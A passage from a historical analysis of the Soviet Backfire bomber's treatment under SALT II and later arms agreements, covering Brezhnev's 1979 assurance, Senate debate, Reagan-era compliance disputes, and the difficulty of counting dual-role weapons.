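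Gromyko still refused to name a rate. He suggested that the Americans state one in their reply and said the Soviet side would not contradict it. By January 1979 this had become a written offer. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brzezinski sent Carter his staff's comments on a Soviet note, which said Moscow would make no denials if the United States publicly put the rate at "[approximately] 30 aircraft annually". The staff wanted the word "approximately" removed because the true number might be 34. They also wanted to know exactly what Gromyko had told Vance in Geneva about the American figure, since Brezhnev was now offering to repeat it to Carter.

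In its reply of 2 February, the United States said it would announce a rate of no more than thirty a year "for the period of the Treaty". It welcomed Soviet willingness to confirm the rate at the highest level and expected Moscow not to contradict the figure.

The Vienna record, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces, goes further than the January offer. In it, Brezhnev himself "confirmed" that production would not exceed thirty a year, without the word "approximately". Carter then stated that the United States was entering into the agreement on the basis of the Soviet commitments, and he called carrying them out "essential to the obligations assumed under the Treaty".

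The Vienna record does not specify how long the limit would last. If it lasted as long as the treaty, until the end of 1985, the Soviet Union could build 30 aircraft a year for six and a half years, or 195 more. That is 39 more than all the heavy bombers it declared. At 34 a year the total would have been 221, so removing "approximately" reduced the possible total by up to 26 bombers.

The limit of thirty aircraft a year resembled the limit of 275 by the end of 1982 that Brezhnev had rejected in January 1976. American officials then expected the Soviet Union to have 120 or so Backfires by October 1977, and adding thirty a year to that figure gives about 277 by the end of 1982. However, a limit on the annual rate never stops the total from growing. By the end of 1985 the total would be about 367, close to the 400 that the House panel feared. The forecast of 120 was probably too high, given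 how few Backfires there were in 1984, but the comparison shows roughly what each side thought it was agreeing to.

The production limit was nevertheless the most useful part of the assurance because it was a specific number that analysts could check using satellite images of the Kazan plant and of aircraft at airfields. It did not require the Soviet Union to cut production, since the plant was already building about thirty a year.

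### A promise outside the treaty

The Backfire assurance consists of a Soviet written statement, an oral confirmation of the production rate, and Carter's declaration. All three are in an American record that Vance signed but no Soviet official did. The assurance is not in either of the documents that both sides signed to cover details that did not fit in SALT II's articles. Carter and Brezhnev signed one, which contained agreed interpretations, and their chief negotiators signed the other, which contained data on each country's forces.

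Under international law, a government can be bound by a promise made outside a treaty. In December 1974, a month after Vladivostok, the International Court of Justice ruled on cases that Australia and New Zealand had brought against France over nuclear tests in the atmosphere. French leaders had said publicly that the tests would end. The court held that these statements bound France because France had intended to be bound, and that they did not have to be in writing or made in exchange for anything. But it also said that courts should read such statements narrowly when the statements limit a government's freedom of action.

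The figure of thirty could therefore have been binding even though Brezhnev gave it orally. It is harder to tell whether the Soviet Union intended to be bound. It had insisted on a unilateral statement and for a time tried to reduce the production clause to a piece of information, which suggests that it wanted to avoid an obligation. But Brezhnev handed over the text at the summit, after the October version had dropped both weakening phrases. Soviet officials had known for more than a year that the United States would say it was relying on the statement. Carter did say so, and the American record contains no Soviet objection. The case for a legal obligation was therefore good on production. It was weaker on refuelling, where the statement expresses only an intention, and there was hardly any case on payload.

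The State Department held that the assurance bound the Soviet Union. Carter's declaration gave the department a second argument, which did not depend on general rules about unilateral statements. If the commitments were essential to the treaty, the United States could treat a breach as grounds for leaving. SALT II allowed either country to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But withdrawal was a poor remedy for a small breach, since no president was likely to abandon limits on more than two thousand Soviet missile launchers because the Kazan plant had built 33 bombers in a year.

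No court was going to decide whether the promise was binding, or settle disputes over the treaty itself. The two governments would have taken a dispute over missile launchers, for example, to the Standing Consultative Commission, which could discuss it but not impose a ruling. Putting the promise in the treaty would therefore have made less practical difference than the legal argument might suggest.

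A treaty clause on the Backfire would have brought the Soviet promise under Article XV, which barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification of compliance with "the provisions of this Treaty". Because the promise was not one of those provisions, the Soviet Union could have argued that Article XV did not apply if it had covered finished Backfires at Kazan or built them in hidden halls. A clause would also have forced the two sides to agree on a text, and perhaps to settle their differences over range and payload before signing.

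### What the Senate made of it

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*. He needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. On 4 July Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, explained the process to Brezhnev in person. In a dinner speech in Vienna, Brezhnev had already warned of "dangerous consequences" if the Senate tried to change the treaty, according to a New Zealand newspaper report of 19 June archived by Papers Past. The senators therefore had to find ways to tighten the Backfire promise without reopening the negotiations.

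The Foreign Relations Committee sorted its conditions into three categories by how they involved the Soviet Union. Category I conditions concerned American policy and did not require the president to tell Moscow anything. Category II conditions stated American positions that the president would formally communicate to Moscow without asking for its agreement. Category III conditions required explicit Soviet agreement before the treaty could enter into force.

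The committee's Category III reservation on the Backfire would have required the Soviet Union to agree that Brezhnev's written statement and his oral confirmation of the production rate were legally binding. The committee had declined to count the bomber when it rejected the amendment on fractional counting, and the reservation was a way to strengthen the promise instead. It was also an implicit criticism of the administration's legal position, since it would have been redundant if the assurance already clearly bound Moscow, as the State Department said. A supporter could answer that the redundancy was an advantage, because a government that had meant its promise would lose nothing by accepting the condition.

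It is hard to judge whether Moscow would have accepted a Category III condition. In April 1978 its negotiators had refused to go beyond a unilateral statement, and the condition would have turned that statement into something close to an agreement. But by Vienna, Brezhnev had given way on the production figure, and a short letter confirming that he meant what he had said would have been a much smaller concession than counting the aircraft toward the treaty's limits.

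The Senate Armed Services Committee was more hostile. In its draft report, it charged that the Soviet statement denied a capability the aircraft already had. If American intelligence was right that a Backfire could reach the United States, no increase in its radius could "enable" it to do so. The clause on radius would prohibit nothing unless one accepted the Soviet description of the aircraft.

The administration's best reply was that the promise was still useful, even if it started from a false description of the bomber, because it barred the Soviet Union from extending the bomber's reach by modifying or refuelling it. That is a fair defence of the refuelling and production clauses, which make sense whatever the bomber's range, but not of the radius clause. To cover an aircraft that already had a marginal capability, the radius clause would have had to forbid any significant increase in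 radius, and the parties would have needed a baseline figure to measure an increase.

The House Armed Services panel had dismissed such a promise in December 1978, before Vienna, for a different reason: it would restrain the bomber only in peacetime. In a nuclear war, no Soviet commander would forgo aerial refueling because of a letter to an American president. But no limit in SALT II would have restrained either country once a war began. The treaty was useful because limits observed in peacetime would determine what weapons each country had at the start of a war.

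By that standard, a limit on production is worth more than a promise not to refuel. The limit leaves fewer bombers on the first day of a war, and no order can create the missing ones. A commander can break the promise not to refuel by sending up whatever tankers he has, though it still has some value if observing it means that the country has few tankers and crews who have not practiced refueling in flight. The panel was right about the existing Backfires and the tankers that could already serve them, but its charge did not apply to aircraft the Soviet Union had not yet built.

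The committees concentrated on whether the statement bound Moscow and whether it was honest. None of them said much about the difference between "will not" and "does not intend", although that would have been a stronger complaint than the panel's.

### Why the treaty was never ratified

According to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), Carter expected a quick agreement when he took office in January 1977, with deep cuts to follow. But the negotiations took almost two and a half years, leaving about six months for ratification before relations with Moscow collapsed.

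The treaty was in trouble well before that. The United States had lost listening posts in Iran that helped it monitor Soviet missile tests. Critics objected that the treaty left the Soviet Union with a class of very large missiles that the United States did not have. Senator Nunn and others wanted higher military spending before they would vote for it. At the end of August the administration announced it had found a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and the uproar delayed the hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the full Senate on 9 November by only nine votes to six. On 20 December the Armed Services Committee concluded in a report that the treaty as it stood was not in the country's security interests. Ten members voted to adopt the report, none voted against it, and seven voted "present".

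Soviet forces entered Afghanistan a few days later. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the Senate floor debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

The Backfire contributed to the opposition but did not decide the outcome. It was a good issue for opponents because, as Carter had foreseen, anyone could understand that the treaty left out a bomber. They used it throughout the autumn. *Salt II Treaty Ambiguities* (Barlow 1979), which the Heritage Foundation published on 29 October, paired the aircraft with the SS-20 missile. But even if the Soviet Union had agreed to count every Backfire, most of the other objections would have remained, and a senator who mainly wanted more military spending would not have changed his vote. The Foreign Relations Committee's reservation suggests that senators inclined to support the treaty thought they could repair the promise. The full Senate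 never voted on the treaty, so nobody can say whether Carter would have won two-thirds without the invasion.

According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter and later Ronald Reagan said that the United States would comply with the treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. This left the status of the Backfire promise uncertain. Carter had strengthened the promise in Vienna by tying it to the treaty's obligations, but those obligations never took legal effect. The Soviet statement on the Backfire did not mention the treaty or make the promise conditional on ratification. An American lawyer in 1980 therefore had a better case for treating the promise as a separate Soviet undertaking than as part of SALT II, the opposite of what Carter had argued when seeking the Senate's approval.

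## Did the promise hold, and how was the bomber treated later?

The Soviet Union kept its promise on production almost exactly, and there is no good evidence that it gave the Backfire a working refuelling capability. The Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviets of acting inconsistently with Brezhnev's 1979 statement, mainly because air force Backfires had visited Arctic airfields, which the statement did not mention. Later agreements classified the bomber differently, and the last promise not to refuel it in flight lapsed in 2009.

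### Thirty a year

American photo-interpreters estimated that the Kazan plant built Backfires at a rate of 30.5 a year between 15 July 1982 and 15 July 1983, slightly above Brezhnev's figure of thirty. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), an interagency paper for an upcoming session of the Standing Consultative Commission, puts the rate for 1984 and early 1985 at about 28, plus or minus several aircraft. If the 1983 estimate had a similar margin of error, it was too imprecise to show whether the plant had exceeded thirty.

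Some critics alleged a larger excess. A list of violations that a member of Congress placed in the Congressional Record gives a rate of 32 to 36 aircraft a year. The plant cannot have kept up that rate from June 1979 to the middle of 1993, because it would have built 448 to 504 aircraft in that time. Dudney and Boyne, in a magazine profile of the aircraft, put total production at 497, which would leave at most 49 for the whole period before the treaty. American officials had expected about 120 by October 1977. The plant may still have exceeded Brezhnev's figure temporarily, because output may have fallen as the Soviet Union broke up. For example, if it built 34 a year from June 1979 to the end of 1983, it built about 18 more than his figure allowed.

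The administration's own evidence suggested a very limited breach. In February 1985 it told Congress in a classified report that production had been "constant at slightly more than 30 per year". This was consistent with Brezhnev's written statement, which promised only not to increase the rate, but it slightly exceeded the 30 a year he had confirmed orally. Brzezinski's staff had thought the true rate might be 34. If so, production was already over the limit when Brezhnev accepted it.

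The promise probably had little effect on production. There were 235 Backfires by 1984, and the plant built about 262 more before production ended in 1993, or roughly 29 a year. That average was close to the old rate, even though the United States stopped observing SALT II in 1986.

### The Arctic airfields

Soviet air force Backfires deployed temporarily to Arctic bases in 1983 and 1984. In the White House's secret directive of 6 February 1985, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), President Reagan judged these deployments inconsistent with the clause on radius. He relied on the American estimate of the bomber's radius because the two sides had never agreed on a figure.

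The reasoning was weak because an aircraft's radius does not depend on where it takes off. Moving the bomber north brings different cities within reach, but Brezhnev had promised not to increase its radius, and his statement set no limits on bases. According to the directive itself, naval Backfires had also used the same airfields since 1975, four years before the promise.

Reagan's next directive, a second *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) dated 20 December, cited further deployments in 1985. It also changed the argument, judging them against a commitment not to give the aircraft "the capability to strike targets" in the United States. This wording described the effect of Arctic basing better, but it did not match the 1979 text, in which the Soviet side said only that it did not "intend" to give the bomber intercontinental capability.

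Washington's objection also depended on which service flew the aircraft. It was reasonable to suspect that an air force crew was more likely to have American targets than a naval crew trained to attack carriers. But that was an argument about mission, and opponents of SALT II had insisted that capability was what mattered. By that standard, the naval aircraft should have caused the same concern.

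Soviet delegates replied in the Standing Consultative Commission that the complaint was "totally groundless". They said the bomber had an "optimal" radius of 2,200 kilometres and could not reach the continental United States from anywhere in the Soviet Union. The two sides had left this radius out of the 1979 statement. Dudney and Boyne give the same combat radius (1,367 miles) alongside an unrefuelled range of about 4,200 miles, so the Soviet figure was probably a real one for a demanding flight.

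By September 1985 all the American intelligence agencies agreed that the Backfire was an intermediate-range bomber, which ended much of the quarrel of 1976. They also agreed that it could reach all or nearly all of the continental United States on a high-altitude, subsonic, one-way flight if it used either Arctic airfields or aerial refuelling. On a round trip, even with both, it could cover only about half the country.

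### Probes, tankers and missiles

The Space Review reports that every Backfire the Americans had seen by August 1976 had a refuelling probe. In 1985 Soviet delegates said the aircraft had no refuelling equipment. American analysts thought most of the evidence supported this claim, but they thought it prudent to assume that the designers had given the newer C model the potential for refuelling.

The Soviet Union therefore seems to have done more than it had promised, since the 1979 statement did not ban probes. It gave up little by leaving them off while it had few tankers, and the aircraft could still be fitted with them later. Even so, Moscow may have observed the most weakly worded clause better than any other.

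In the 1970s critics had warned that Bison bombers converted into tankers could refuel Backfires. By 1985 the Soviet Union was claiming such conversions to take Bisons out of the SALT II count. American intelligence accepted a small number of them but judged that other supposed tankers were still bombers, and the State Department thought the Soviet Union might have to destroy up to 30 Bisons or an equal number of other weapons. If the Americans were right, fewer tankers were available for Backfires than Moscow claimed.

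The list in the Congressional Record also included a charge that the Soviet Union had put long-range missiles on Backfires. Brezhnev's statement did not mention missiles, but the treaty counted any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 kilometres. If proven, the charge would have been more serious than a few extra aircraft a year, because the treaty could then have counted the whole type. Soviet delegates denied that the bomber had such missiles. Reagan's directives include a finding on the subject, but government censors blacked out most of it before release.

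| Complaint | Relevant commitment | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Production slightly above thirty a year | Oral figure of thirty; written promise not to increase the rate | Possible small breach of the oral figure; no shown breach of the written promise |
| Air force Backfires at Arctic bases | No increase in radius; no limit on bases | Complaint about something the Soviet side had not promised |
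| Potential for refuelling | No intention to provide intercontinental capability this way | No shown breach |
| Long-range missiles | Treaty rule on cruise missiles over 600 kilometres | Unresolved in the public record |

### How seriously did Washington take it?

The Backfire was a minor part of the Reagan administration's case that the Soviet Union was not complying with arms control agreements. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, of 1 February 1985, summarised the public findings without naming the bomber and said that some other issues would remain secret for the time being. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance*, a published version of a later report, had separate headings for the bomber's intercontinental capability and its production rate.

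In September 1985 American agencies disagreed about whether to raise the matter again at the next session of the Standing Consultative Commission. The State Department, ACDA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the American commissioner wanted to leave it alone. They argued that the latest intelligence no longer supported the production charge, and all but the Joint Chiefs added that the Arctic deployments had not recurred. Only the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to raise it, arguing that the bomber could still strike the United States and that some of the new intelligence strengthened the case. The Joint Chiefs had wanted the Backfire counted in the 1970s, but now sided with the agencies that had been more willing to excuse it.

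Reagan's December directive repeated the Arctic finding and extended it to 1985. Either the air force had gone back to the Arctic after the September paper, or analysts had since found a visit from earlier that year. *Arms experts fault report* (1985), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quoted an American official who called the resulting public report a "political document" that lacked balance. The official was criticising the whole report, not the section on the Backfire.

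By March 1987 the administration had settled on its wording. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, listed four Soviet violations of SALT II, including a prohibited new missile and too many delivery vehicles. He put the Backfire in a separate list, where he called the Arctic deployments "inconsistent" with a political commitment and said that the Soviet Union had "evidently" built slightly more than thirty bombers a year until 1984. He called neither a violation, although the administration had every reason to list as many violations as it could.

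The phrase "political commitment" was also weaker than the State Department's position in 1979, when it told the Senate that the assurance was binding. Reagan announced the end of American observance of SALT II on 27 May 1986, and the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits that November. The 1985 interagency paper had called the Backfire statement an integral part of the SALT II commitment. On that view, the United States could no longer expect the Soviet Union to honour the statement. If the statement was an independent promise, it survived, but Washington made little further use of it before the next treaty.

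### Conventional aircraft, medium bomber

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, finally counted the Backfire, but as a conventional weapon. The treaty limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft that NATO and the Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its list of combat aircraft includes the Tu-22M along with the American F-16 and F-111. Each alliance could have 6,800 combat aircraft, so the Backfire came under the same kind of limit as the American aircraft in Europe that Moscow had long called forward-based systems.

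The treaty did not limit land-based naval aircraft, which the signatories covered with a separate political pledge of no more than 430 for each alliance. An air force Backfire west of the Urals therefore counted under the treaty, while an identical naval one came under the pledge. Neither limit applied to a Backfire moved to a base in Siberia.

Eight months later the two superpowers signed START, the successor to SALT II. The Americans had again asked to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber, and the Soviets had again refused. They compromised on another side assurance, which the Soviet foreign minister gave the US Secretary of State in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* explains that the Soviet Union promised not to give the bomber intercontinental capability in any way, including by equipping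 it for refuelling in flight. It also promised to have no more than 300 air force and 200 naval Backfires, and not to transfer unused places between the two limits.

The 1991 declaration was a better text than Brezhnev's. It turned his stated intention on refuelling into a promise and mentioned equipment, which satellites might detect. It also capped the total number of bombers, not just the annual rate of production. But it was openly "politically binding", which the American analysis distinguishes from a legal obligation. A government could withdraw without legal penalty, and the remedy for a breach was a political response.

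The combined ceiling of 500 required no cut in the total, because the plant only ever built 497 aircraft. The naval limit may have mattered more. The navy had received roughly half of the aircraft, or about 248, although accidents and retirements would have left fewer in service.

The United States protected its own dual-role weapon in the same way. On the same day, both governments declared that they would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea, which was more than the United States had or planned to have. It had refused to limit them in the treaty because it said they were not strategic, the same reason Moscow gave for leaving out the Backfire, and that nobody could verify a limit. Fifteen years after Kissinger tried to trade sea-launched cruise missiles for Backfires, both were still outside the main count.

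START also set a range threshold, which SALT II had lacked. It defined a heavy bomber as one of a type with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres, or one equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The Backfire's range, known after the Cold War to be about 6,800 kilometres, falls below that threshold. So do all the CIA's 1976 estimates, but the Air Force's estimate of 10,000 kilometres would have made it a heavy bomber. Under this rule, the aircraft's classification in 1976 would have depended on which agency's estimate was right.

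In 1986 the Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power* listed the Backfire among "intercontinental-capable" bombers. By the middle of 1991 it was also classed as a conventional combat aircraft in the agreement on conventional forces in Europe and as a medium bomber in a declaration attached to START. The labels reflected different aims rather than changes to the aircraft. Negotiators on conventional forces wanted to limit what could fight in Europe, while the START negotiators wanted to limit what could cross between continents. The Backfire was well suited to fighting in Europe but poorly suited to intercontinental missions, so it could reasonably be counted under the first agreement and not under START.

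### After the promises lapsed

The 1991 declaration was to last only as long as START, which expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, entered into force in 2011 and kept the 8,000-kilometre threshold. It named the Bear and the newer Tu-160 as Russia's heavy bombers but not the Backfire, and Russia gave no new assurance about that aircraft. Russia suspended its participation in the conventional forces treaty in 2007 and formally withdrew in November 2023.

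Russia has since been rebuilding some old Backfires as the Tu-22M3M, which first flew in December 2018. Russian press reports have said that the modernised version can refuel in flight. If so, Russia has made the change that both Brezhnev's 1979 statement and the 1991 declaration were meant to prevent, but it has not broken the declaration, which lapsed in 2009. Having renounced SALT II in 1986, the United States would be poorly placed to argue that the 1979 statement had no expiry date and still applies.

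A refuelling probe would probably not have brought the aircraft into New START either. The treaty's range test presumably meant unrefuelled range, since almost any aircraft able to refuel in flight could exceed 8,000 kilometres by doing so repeatedly. An important physical change to the Tu-22M3M may therefore have had no effect on its category, although the Backfire's category had changed before 1991 with little change to the aircraft.

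The Backfire has been used in combat as a conventional bomber, in or near Soviet and Russian territory. According to Dudney and Boyne, it first saw action in Afghanistan in 1984, flew about 100 sorties against rebels in Chechnya in the mid-1990s, and suffered its first combat loss over Georgia in 2008. Since 2022 Russia has used it to launch conventional missiles at Ukraine. Ukrainian officials said that Backfires fired the missiles that hit a shopping centre in Kremenchuk in June 2022 and a block of flats in Dnipro in January 2023. This record fits the peripheral mission that most American agencies had expected, but it does not establish whether any Soviet crews also had nuclear targets in the United States.

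War and age have reduced the Backfire force far more than any agreement did. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian drones attacked Belaya air base, near Irkutsk in Siberia, and destroyed at least four Backfires, according to The Space Review. It estimates that the war has destroyed about ten and that Russia probably has fewer than 60 left, although the exact number is not public. Ukraine had inherited about 60, agreed in the 1990s to scrap nearly all of them, and later did so. It kept a few for a museum, so it had one to study when working out where best to hit the bomber.

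The drones at Belaya also destroyed Bears, which New START counted. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, which removed the last treaty limit on the Bears. The Backfire's legal position did not change, because New START had never counted it and the Soviet promises about it had lapsed long before.

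## Why do dual-role systems defeat counting by category?

A counting rule works best when the things it counts share a property that the other side can see, that changes slowly, and that closely tracks the danger the parties want to limit. A missile silo meets all three conditions because satellites can photograph it, digging one takes many months, and its only use is to launch a missile. A dual-role system serves one purpose that the agreement limits and another that it doesn't, and it usually has no single property that meets all three conditions. The table compares six properties of the Backfire against these conditions.

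| Property | Visible to satellites? | Slow to change? | Tied to an attack on the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Yes | Yes | No, the same type flew both missions |
| Unrefuelled range | Only by estimate | Mostly | Partly |
| Refuelling probe | Yes, in a good photograph | No | Only with tankers |
| Base | Yes | No | Partly |
| Number of Soviet tankers | Yes | Yes | Partly, since they also served other bombers |
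| Crew's orders | No | No | Yes |

Satellites could easily identify a Backfire, but knowing the type of aircraft did not reveal whether its mission was strategic. That depended on the crew's orders, which satellites could not observe and Moscow could change overnight.

### One weapon in several categories

While SALT II was still under negotiation, Christoph Bertram (1978) argued in *The future of arms control, pt.II* that weapons with several missions "cannot be pinned down in any category". Bertram directed the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London and had given the paper at a conference in the summer of 1977. In the core of the argument, which Croker quotes, Bertram says that negotiators restrict categories of weapon in order to restrict military performance. This works as long as a weapon's visible size and configuration are a reliable guide to its performance and mission.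 Weapons with several missions were making size and configuration unreliable guides, so limiting a category would do less and less to limit what armed forces could do.

Lothar Ruehl, whose paper in the same series Croker also quotes, added that neither functional nor geographic criteria would work for a grey-area weapon, and that any attempt to define one was "foredoomed to failure". That was too strong, since START defined a heavy bomber in 1991 using a range threshold that left the Backfire out. The trend Bertram described also did not affect every weapon. The superpowers went on counting silos and submarine launch tubes for decades, because size and configuration remained a good guide to those. Bertram's argument holds for weapons with more than one mission, and the damage they do to a treaty depends on how many there are.

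### Degrees of capability

Counting by category treats every weapon as either strategic or not, although range, payload and accuracy vary by degree. The unrefuelled ranges in Croker's table of aircraft run from 1,400 to 10,000 nautical miles. Wherever negotiators draw a line on that scale, they will count an aircraft just above it the same as the world's best bomber and leave out one with slightly less range.

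Governments have met the same difficulty in controlling exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries that dates from 1987, puts missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres in Category I, which its members should rarely export. This threshold covered large surveillance drones as well as missiles. According to a speaker in *MTCR Reform* (2025), a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the first Trump administration moved drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour to the looser Category II, although their range and payload had not changed. American officials added speed as a test because range and payload no longer separated the weapons they feared from the aircraft they were willing to sell. Speed is also a matter of degree, so the new threshold has the same weakness as the old one.

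### Changes after signing

SALT II took more than six years to negotiate, but a Backfire squadron could change bases in an afternoon. Negotiators cannot revise a treaty that quickly, so a limit on use has to restrict something the new use requires that takes a long time to acquire, such as tankers or trained crews. If the new use requires nothing of that kind, the other side gets no warning of the change.

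Upgrades are slower but harder to classify. Croker cites research on the Soviet habit of improving a basic airframe in many small steps. Together, such changes could have extended the Backfire's range without any one of them making it a new type of aircraft. The House Armed Services panel said that the Soviet Union could make significant improvements that American sensors would miss, while the Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought they would probably detect a large-scale effort. In April 1978 Vance did not press for a ban on upgrades to range and payload, because he was unsure that anyone could verify it.

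The Foreign Relations Committee tried to fill the gap with a formal notice to Moscow that any significant increase in the bomber's range or payload would be inconsistent with Brezhnev's statement and would justify American withdrawal from the treaty. But the notice, as Croker describes it, gave no figure for "significant", and Soviet officials had already replied that American interpretations did not bind them. Without a figure, the two governments could have argued for years about which of a series of small improvements was significant.

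### The price of counting and of not counting

If the Soviet Union had built 400 Backfires and given half of them to the navy, counting them all would have used 200 places under the aggregate limit for aircraft whose main job was to attack ships. A treaty about intercontinental war would thus have heavily penalized preparing for war at sea. A government will resist such a penalty even if it has no plan to use the weapon in the way the treaty is meant to limit.

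Leaving the weapon out has the opposite effect, because countries can build it without using up their allowance and have reason to build as close to the line as possible. Navies did this in the 1920s. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It limited each other warship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but not how many a country could have. The main naval powers then built one class of cruiser after another at or near 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns.

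There is little sign that the Soviet Union responded to the Backfire's exemption in this way, since the Kazan plant built about thirty a year both before and after 1979. The exemption did tempt Washington. According to Croker, "count or counter" began as General Jones's idea, and by "counter" he meant costly improvements to American defences. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, instead proposed an American Backfire, which would not have counted either. Jones publicly rejected that in July 1978, saying that he would not advocate building one merely because the Soviet Union had one, and that the United States should do so only if it needed such an aircraft.

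### Why not look more closely?

Inspectors might see what satellites cannot, but governments often refuse to admit them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why. A state will sign an agreement only if it can detect cheating on a scale that matters, but the monitoring this requires also shows it where the other side's forces are and how they might be beaten. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to detect such cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. Coe and Vaynman argue that there is often no such level, and they support the claim with the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

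The argument fits one part of the Backfire dispute, the disagreement over range. An American team could have settled the bomber's range by measuring its tanks and watching it fly until its fuel ran out. But it would also have learned a good deal about how the aircraft would attack a carrier or get through NATO's defences, the missions the Soviet Union cared about most. Even then, inspection would not have ended the dispute, because officials who agreed on the facts still disagreed about whether to count the bomber.

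Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off worse. They compare military and civilian uses along two dimensions. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on the technology's physical features, how far the two development paths diverge, where and how the owner deploys the technology, and how fast a civilian item can become a military one. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector can learn about things the agreement does not cover. Combining the two dimensions gives four predictions.

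| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles from about 1970 | Some limits, with little or restricted inspection: warships, combat aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Limits possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear reactors and fuel plants | "Dead zone": anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons |

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Because some changed over time, they counted 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone, where Vaynman and Volpe also expect artificial intelligence to fall. The only major agreement there was the convention banning biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

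Their most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one group to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could tell the two apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in the SALT talks.

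Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification, because American officials were confident they could recognise a Soviet orbital weapon. Ten years later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. Those talks failed, as did two later attempts in the 1980s.

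Nuclear power shows that ambiguity alone does not prevent an agreement. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so satellites are of limited use in telling which it is doing. Yet most countries accept international inspectors at their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe explain this by the narrowness of the technology, since an inspector in a reactor hall learns very little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

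The evidence has limits. In 1964 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have kept it there, so it had a strong reason to refuse whatever the inspection terms. American satellites also improved before SALT I, although Vaynman and Volpe argue that the 1971 estimate relied on differences between the rockets themselves. They score each technology as high or low by weighing several attributes, which leaves room for judgment in close cases. They do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome.

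Applying this framework to the Backfire also requires an adjustment, because the bomber had no civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe put aircraft among the technologies whose military versions are easy to recognise, but the Americans had to tell two military missions apart. The same four tests show why this was hard: the aircraft for both missions looked alike, they came from the same factory, their bases overlapped, and a crew could switch missions in hours.

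### The conventional cruise missile

Cruise missiles raised the same difficulty more clearly, because the nuclear and conventional versions could look identical from the outside. The United States wanted long-range cruise missiles of both kinds, and Carter at first opposed limiting the conventional ones. In November 1978, Croker reports, Brzezinski asked what would happen if the Soviet Union put long-range cruise missiles on the Backfire and declared them conventional. Under the rule the Americans wanted, the bomber would not have been counted, and American intelligence would have had little confidence that the warheads were conventional. Carter gave way and accepted limits on both kinds.

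The negotiators tried to keep the classification of cruise missiles from depending on the warhead. The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, defines a cruise missile as a "weapon-delivery" vehicle, without mentioning nuclear weapons. If a missile had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of its type counted as long-range. Unarmed drones were exempt only if their external design set them apart, and neither country could convert them into long-range missiles or convert long-range missiles into drones.

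The SALT II rule closed the loophole but also restricted a legitimate use. If the United States had put a conventional missile with a range of 700 kilometres on a fighter-bomber, every aircraft of that type would have counted as a heavy bomber unless visible differences excluded it, because the treaty defined a bomber as any aircraft type originally built to carry bombs or missiles. Carter accepted this restriction because he could not otherwise stop Moscow from using an exemption for conventional missiles. START later applied its bomber rule only to nuclear cruise missiles, but it required conventional ones to be distinguishable from them and, unlike SALT II, gave each side the right to inspect the other's weapons.

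### What negotiators have tried

A list of types works by agreement, so it can settle a case that no definition would. The Tu-142, which hunted submarines, was a close relative of the Bear, which counted as a heavy bomber. SALT II declared the Tu-142, in its then-current configuration, "of a type different" from heavy bombers without requiring any visible difference. The parties added that the exemption set no precedent. This was quick and clear, but it gave them no principle for classifying later aircraft.

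SALT II exempted an aircraft of a counted type if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not perform the mission the treaty limited. The Soviet Union used 31 Bisons as tankers and undertook to give them such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

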